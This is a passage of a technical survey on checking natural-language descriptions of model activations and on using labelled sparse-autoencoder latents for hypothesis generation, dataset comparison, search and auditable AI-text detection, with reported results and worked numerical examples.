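A true description may not have come from the activation it describes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares verbalizers with a control, a language model that does the same task using only the input text. If the control does as well as the verbalizer, the task can't show that the verbalizer found anything in the activation that it couldn't have learned from the text. Li and colleagues found that the control did as well on commonly used tasks, and that verbalizers often drew on their own knowledge rather than that of the model they were describing.

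Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their five tests have this weakness. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all of them. It would probably also do well on Denamganaï's comparisons, since the conversation itself shows whether the subject was trademarks or copyright.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for cases in which the activation would have an advantage over the text. They chose three things that a text may reveal only indirectly: a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen3-8B guessed each one under 32 wordings of the question, once from the text and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's own activations. Its guesses from the descriptions were more accurate for nearly every wording.

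This result favours the verbalizer, but it depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so the text contained information that Qwen3-8B missed. The verbalizer had also learned its style from lists written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and might have learned some of that model's skill at noticing such information. A fair control therefore needs a text reader at least as capable as every model that helped train the verbalizer.

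The evidence is less favourable for claims about a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer.

The reconstructor needs a similar control, because a verbalizer could quote the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version on activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, had an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA, so copying the last few words could achieve most of the NLA's score.

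### Rewarding more than the average

One proposed fix changes the reconstructor's task. Lek and colleagues point out that a reconstructor that gives a single answer does best by predicting the average of all the activations that fit the description. Adding information to the description therefore doesn't improve the reconstruction if it leaves this average unchanged.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four did. If $\mu$ is the average of the vectors that fit, and all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

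$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

which is 2 with the description and 2 without it. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, $x = ah + b\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and is actually (1, 0). With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, let the noisy copy be (0.5, 0.5). From the copy alone, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.22, 0.22), with a squared error of 0.66. The description "horizontal" excludes (0, 1) and (0, −1), which moves the best estimate to about (0.44, 0) and reduces the error to 0.32. Flow-NLA bases the verbalizer's reward on the errors at many levels of noise.

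The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or failed to support.

| Target model | Released NLA | Same recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | none | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the others for answering questions and had fewer writing defects. Its main benefit was avoiding the increase in unsupported claims that the usual training caused. Unsupported claims stayed near or below their level after the warm start, but they still made up well over half of all claims. The mathematical argument explains why the new reward credits more information, but it gives no reason to expect fewer falsehoods. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can still favour unsupported wording.

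### Stopping earlier and checking facts

Another remedy is to train for less time. Bazzani and Mossing followed their tests through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising, such as the score for naming a concept that the researchers had added to the activation, while others stalled. Two scores fell even as reconstruction continued to improve. These were for identifying a book's historical period and for mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had answered without written working. The researchers suggest that training replaces information of little use for reconstruction with information that helps more. If they are right, the best point to stop depends on what the analyst wants to know, and she can't identify it from the FVE.

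They also rewarded accuracy directly for 50 extra steps at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations, and the verbalizer's reward rose for correct claims and fell for errors. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate, with little harm to the other scores except on the test with added concepts.

The verbalizer became vague when such a reward was applied throughout training. One source text described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward throughout referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting". The second description is true but fits thousands of texts. Like an overly broad label, it avoids errors by including little specific information, so a count of false claims should be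 paired with a measure of informativeness.

A reward of this kind can also train a verbalizer to write descriptions that are true of the text but not of the vector, because the judge checks the description against the text and has no access to the activation. If the text mentions 463 patients but the activation no longer encodes that number, the judge will still reward a verbalizer that guesses it correctly.

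Dingeto's fix, called RECAP, changes the target model by adding simple linear classifiers during its training, so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic scenes, new verbalizers stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On a small real language model, Pythia-160M, 44–46% of the chosen words that the verbalizer reported were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. Classifiers that read the activation directly were still more precise than the verbalizer. RECAP can't help with a finished model and covers only facts that someone chose beforehand, so it is closer to building dimensions with known meanings than to discovering what an existing vector encodes.

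### What would carry over to other embeddings

An analyst can calculate the squared error and the FVE for any vector, so she could train an NLA for film or satellite embeddings. The warm start would need suitable texts, which could introduce errors. For example, if a film's vector comes only from ratings, a verbalizer trained on plot summaries will write about plots, whether or not the ratings contain any information about them.

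For text embeddings, the embedding model can replace the reconstructor, as in ELM's semantic consistency test. A fixed embedding model can't learn a private code with the verbalizer. But copying is a greater danger, because a verbalizer that recovered the original text word for word would get a perfect score without explaining what the embedding model had kept or discarded.

The NLA numbers are less likely to carry over to text embeddings than the methods are. An NLA describes the activation at one token, where the model is preparing to predict the next one, which may be why the last few words matter so much. A text embedding has to represent the whole text, and could contain more or fewer of its details. Nobody has yet measured what share of the claims in a text embedding's description is supported by the vector.

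The claim test is easy to apply. For the cancelled ferry, the analyst embeds the description once with "strike" and once with "fog" and compares both with the original vector. She also measures how much the cosine moves after changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "cancelled" with "called off". If the "fog" version is closer to the original by clearly more than that amount, she has evidence against the strike. If the two versions are about equally close, the vector may contain nothing about the cause, and she should delete that claim from the description even if the report confirms it.

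## How labelled dimensions hold up in data analysis and search

Analysts use labelled dimensions for tasks such as learning what makes a headline popular or finding documents with a certain property. Some of the resulting conclusions are easy to test without the embedding. If an analyst infers from a labelled dimension that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, she can have someone mark which new headlines mention surprise and compare their clicks with those of the rest. If the label is wrong, she loses little more than the effort of the test. In other uses nobody runs such a test, and any error in the label carries over into the result.

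### From an embedding to a list of hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that includes the test as a step. It starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings. The researchers embed the texts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors, so this evidence comes from text embeddings rather than a language model's internal activations.

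A regression then predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty on coefficient size that the researchers adjust until exactly 20 latents have nonzero coefficients. For each of these 20, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then writes three candidate labels. The researchers keep the label that best helps GPT-4o-mini separate 100 texts that activate the latent strongly from 100 that activate it weakly.

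Each label is now a hypothesis about the outcome. To test it, GPT-4o-mini marks whether each text in a set not used in the earlier steps fits the label. A second regression then predicts the outcome from these yes/no marks, without the embedding or the SAE.

Movva and colleagues did this for three collections. The first contained pairs of headlines for the same article on the news site Upworthy, which had shown each reader one version at random. The second contained Yelp restaurant reviews with their ratings, and the third contained speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with each speaker's party. The held-out sets had about 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speech extracts.

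They ran three other methods for comparison. BERTopic sorts embeddings into clusters, which a language model names. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name the network's units. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per collection, and the table shows how many were statistically significant on the held-out texts.

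| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Luck can't explain the 45 significant results, because at the researchers' Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, 60 hypotheses unrelated to the outcome would produce about 0.15. The comparison with the other methods is less secure, because NLParam and HypoGeniC could use only 20,000 training texts due to their cost, while HypotheSAEs used 200,000 for Yelp and 114,000 for Congress. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than GPT-4o, to generate its hypotheses. But HypotheSAEs also did best on the headlines, where every method could use the full training set.

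HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better overall than HypotheSAEs, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 against 0.76, partly by using hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

Many of the findings were also new. On the headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses remained significant after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study of the same data. For Congress, 33 of the 100 hypotheses they generated were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after they controlled for a published list of 300 partisan phrases.

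### What a significant hypothesis establishes

With thousands of texts, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Speeches that discuss economic growth were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican, yet that hypothesis is among the 15 significant ones for Congress. The 15 hypotheses that failed the significance test aren't necessarily false. The regression includes all 20 at once, so when two hypotheses are both about rude staff, either may fail the test because they overlap.

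A significant result also doesn't identify a cause. The strongest Republican marker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to speed up business. It probably reflects Republican control of the Senate at the time more than the party's beliefs. The same problem applies to the headlines, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single properties. A headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or mention a video.

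An analyst can deal with some of these problems when she selects the latents. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that the selection accounts for variables she names, such as policy area or period. This matters if a concept is typical of one party in debates on defence and of the other in debates on health, because the two effects could cancel out in the full collection.

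The marks come from GPT-4o-mini, which also helped choose the labels. If its marks for "discomfort or embarrassment" differ from those a human reader would give, the result may not hold for human marks. Having people mark a few hundred of the same texts would show whether it does.

### How predictive power gets lost in the label

A latent can predict an outcome well even when its label predicts it badly. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 travel reviews and knows which writers asked for a refund. Latent 4071, the invented latent for delays and cancellations, is active on 100 of them. She labels it "apologies to passengers". The label fits 100 reviews, but only 50 of those activate the latent, so the label's precision and recall are both 0.5.

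| Reviews | Number | Asked for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active, apology | 50 | 40 |
| Latent active, no apology | 50 | 40 |
| Latent inactive, apology | 50 | 10 |
| Latent inactive, no apology | 850 | 170 |

Of the reviews that activate the latent, 80% ask for a refund, compared with 20% of the rest, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the reviews are grouped by whether they contain an apology instead, the latent is unchanged but the gap shrinks to 27 points, because 50% of the reviews with an apology ask for a refund, compared with 23% of the rest.

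Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this change. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text fits the label, and let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome $Y$ between texts with a 1 and texts with a 0. If $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\big)}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, so the label's gap must be at least 4 points. If precision and recall were both 0.9, the gap would have to be at least 49 points. An accurate label for a predictive latent must therefore also be predictive.

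But the limit applies in both directions, so an inaccurate label can also predict better than its latent. Suppose that all 50 reviews that contain an apology and activate the latent ask for a refund, as do 40 of the 50 that contain an apology but don't activate it. If another 30 refund requests come from reviews that activate the latent without an apology, and 140 from reviews with neither, the latent's gap is still 60 points, but the label's is 71. The hypothesis about apologies would easily pass the held-out test, even though the label is wrong about half the texts that activate latent 4071. The test confirms that a concept predicts an outcome, but not that the dimension encodes that concept.

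Real labels for the same latent can differ a good deal in how well they predict ratings. Researchers wrote ten labels for each of 20 Yelp latents and compared the label with the highest F1 against the one with the lowest. The higher-scoring label predicted ratings more accurately for 17 of the 20 latents. For one latent, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variance in ratings, while a vaguer label about the restaurant attempting to respond to a problem or complaint explained 0.3%.

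The average loss was much smaller. On Yelp, replacing the 20 latents' values with yes/no marks for their labels lowered $R^2$ by 0.06. Bad labels, mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, or the loss of detail in turning graded values into yes or no could each explain the drop. On Congress, $R^2$ did not fall at this step. Choosing among three labels also made little difference on Congress. Using the first label GPT-4o wrote gave 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15, and it cut the cost from $1.29 to $0.15.

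Movva and colleagues also tested whether the method could recover known categories. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five categories, then had the method identify those categories. All five labels were related to the right category, but three were too narrow or too broad. One named New York state routes when the category covered roads across the north-eastern United States. The researchers had chosen how strongly the example texts should activate each dimension so that the labels would be about as specific as the categories, which an analyst who doesn't already know the categories can't do.

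### Changes between generations of OpenAI models

The toolkit by Jiang and colleagues uses labelled latents to compare collections of text when there is no outcome to predict. Its latents come from a language model's activations, so its results may not hold for an ordinary embedding model.

In one case study, five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 answered 1,000 chat prompts. The researchers looked for latents that were active on a larger share of the answers with each generation, and wrote new labels for them. Answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also offered personalised follow-ups, such as going further into a particular detail.

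A language model judge then recorded which answers had each property. The published trends are the judge's counts, so a latent with a bad label can't create a trend by itself. With 1,000 answers, sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points either way. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the language-model work in the study, and a judge with similar tendencies to the explainer may accept the same vague descriptions. Longer answers also have more room for trade-offs and offers of help, so the count is worth repeating on answers of similar length.

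The researchers tested another finding more strictly. Latents for role-play in the prompt and for personified objects in the answer had occurred together more often with each model generation. The researchers had GPT-4o write 185 new role-play prompts, and the judge checked the models' answers for personified objects. The rate rose across generations, and GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer.

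### "I hope it is correct"

The toolkit's most convincing result concerns Tulu-3, an open model made by training Llama 3.1 8B further on example prompts and answers. In a sample of 10,000 examples, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answer. The labels alone don't explain this odd combination, but the researchers read the examples and found that the answers to many mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

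They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned to produce the sentence and which prompts triggered it. They compared examples with and without the sentence and identified five prompt features that might matter. They then wrote new prompts that varied these features and counted how often Tulu-3's answers included the sentence. Problems that had several parts and involved a character triggered it, sometimes even when the task was to write code. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different model built on Llama 3.1, never produced it.

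Anyone can repeat this test by searching the answers for five words, without an SAE, a label or a judge's interpretation of the text. The Tulu-3 documentation also independently explains the result, since it shows that the model that generated the examples had been instructed to use the sentence. The researchers would probably have reached the same conclusion if the "hope" latent had been labelled "polite endings", as long as the label was odd enough to make them read the examples.

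### Against asking a language model directly

A simpler method is to give the texts to a language model and ask what stands out. Jiang and colleagues tried this for each task, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it didn't find the Tulu-3 sentence. In another test, they hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the patterns, but the language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

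Each method proposed up to ten ways in which one chat model differed from nine others, and the judge counted how often each difference appeared in the answers. These counts confirmed the latents' proposals more often, and those proposals described larger differences on average. The latent method also processed only about 3.5 million tokens, compared with 25 to 28 million for the language model. When only two sets of answers were compared, the methods were about equally reliable, and the language model's proposals sometimes covered slightly more of the answers.

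The largest differences could be found without an SAE. Both approaches found that Grok-4 ends with an invitation to continue the conversation about 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which had the next highest rate. On film descriptions with known genres, GPT-5 named the genre better than the latents did, scoring 0.90 against 0.75 for similarity to the right answer, even though it gave one description and the SAE offered five labels. On answers rewritten in a known tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the latents scored 0.80. The advantage of labelled latents therefore seems to be in finding rare or unexpected patterns across many texts, and newer language models may have narrowed it.

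Drawing on a wider set of studies, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Position*, arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. They also created HypotheSAEs, so they have an interest in the claim about discovery, but it fits the evidence here. Bad labels also do the least harm in discovery, because the next step is to test what was found.

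### Search by label

Search leaves less room for error. In the toolkit, a user describes a property in words, and the system finds latents with similar labels and ranks documents by how active those latents are. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a document about loops, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating a French phrase, because a latent was labelled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop".

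On six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries each, this method matched or beat ordinary embeddings at finding texts that a language-model judge considered relevant. Combining it with the strongest ordinary method gave the best results. The experiment tests the labels as a group, since only the labels connect the query to the latents. But a user running a single search doesn't have the judge's verdicts. If the loop latent had the wrong label, she would get the wrong documents or miss the right ones without knowing it.

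### When the label is the explanation

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses no written labels for latents. It presents SAEfarer, a tool for understanding models that sort texts into classes, such as news articles into sport or business. For each latent in the classifier's activations, SAEfarer shows the texts that activate it most and a table of the classifier's right and wrong answers on all the texts that activate it. Users work out each latent's meaning themselves and can type in a text to see whether it activates the latent.

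The user therefore has to interpret the latents, with the usual risk of generalising from the top examples. Five doctoral students tried the tool in a pilot and found it useful for locating latents linked to the classifier's errors, but some had trouble reproducing certain latents' behaviour with their own texts. They also wanted to see whole articles, because the displayed snippets could leave out the words that mattered. The pilot assessed the tool's usability and didn't measure how often the students' interpretations were right.

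In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text from SAE latents of the language model Gemma 2 2B, so that a teacher or editor could see the reasons for a verdict. They tested each latent's label by having a language model use it to predict how strongly 50 documents activated the latent. The strictest detectors in their main comparison used only latents whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.7.

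A detector can lose little performance when it uses only well-labelled latents. On unfamiliar texts, AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.953 for the detector whose SAE had received extra training on the task's documents, and from 0.942 to 0.882 for the one whose SAE had not. With only well-labelled latents, both still did better than an opaque detector made by training Gemma directly, which had an AUROC of 0.856.

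The researchers then gave Gemini one label at a time and had it rewrite a document to remove only the property the label described. In AI-written and human peer reviews, the latents that passed the filter moved by 0.55 to 0.74 on a normalised scale when targeted, while other latents moved by 0.07 to 0.14. The effect of each rewrite on the detector's verdict correlated at about 0.8 with the latent's calculated importance, compared with 0.41 to 0.62 on a more varied collection. Gemini had access to the label but not the latent, so these results are good evidence that the labels describe something the detector uses.

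A label that is too broad can still pass. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the label is just "Tom", an editor told to remove "Tom" will remove every instance, including those after "Hello", and the latent will fall to zero as predicted. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their latents almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

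That error matters more here than it would in HypotheSAEs. One of the strongest signs that Llama had written a review was a latent labelled "the word thorough". An analyst studying AI writing could count the word in new reviews, and her finding would hold whatever the latent responds to. But a reviewer accused of using AI needs to know whether the latent responded to that word in their review, and counting the word doesn't show this.
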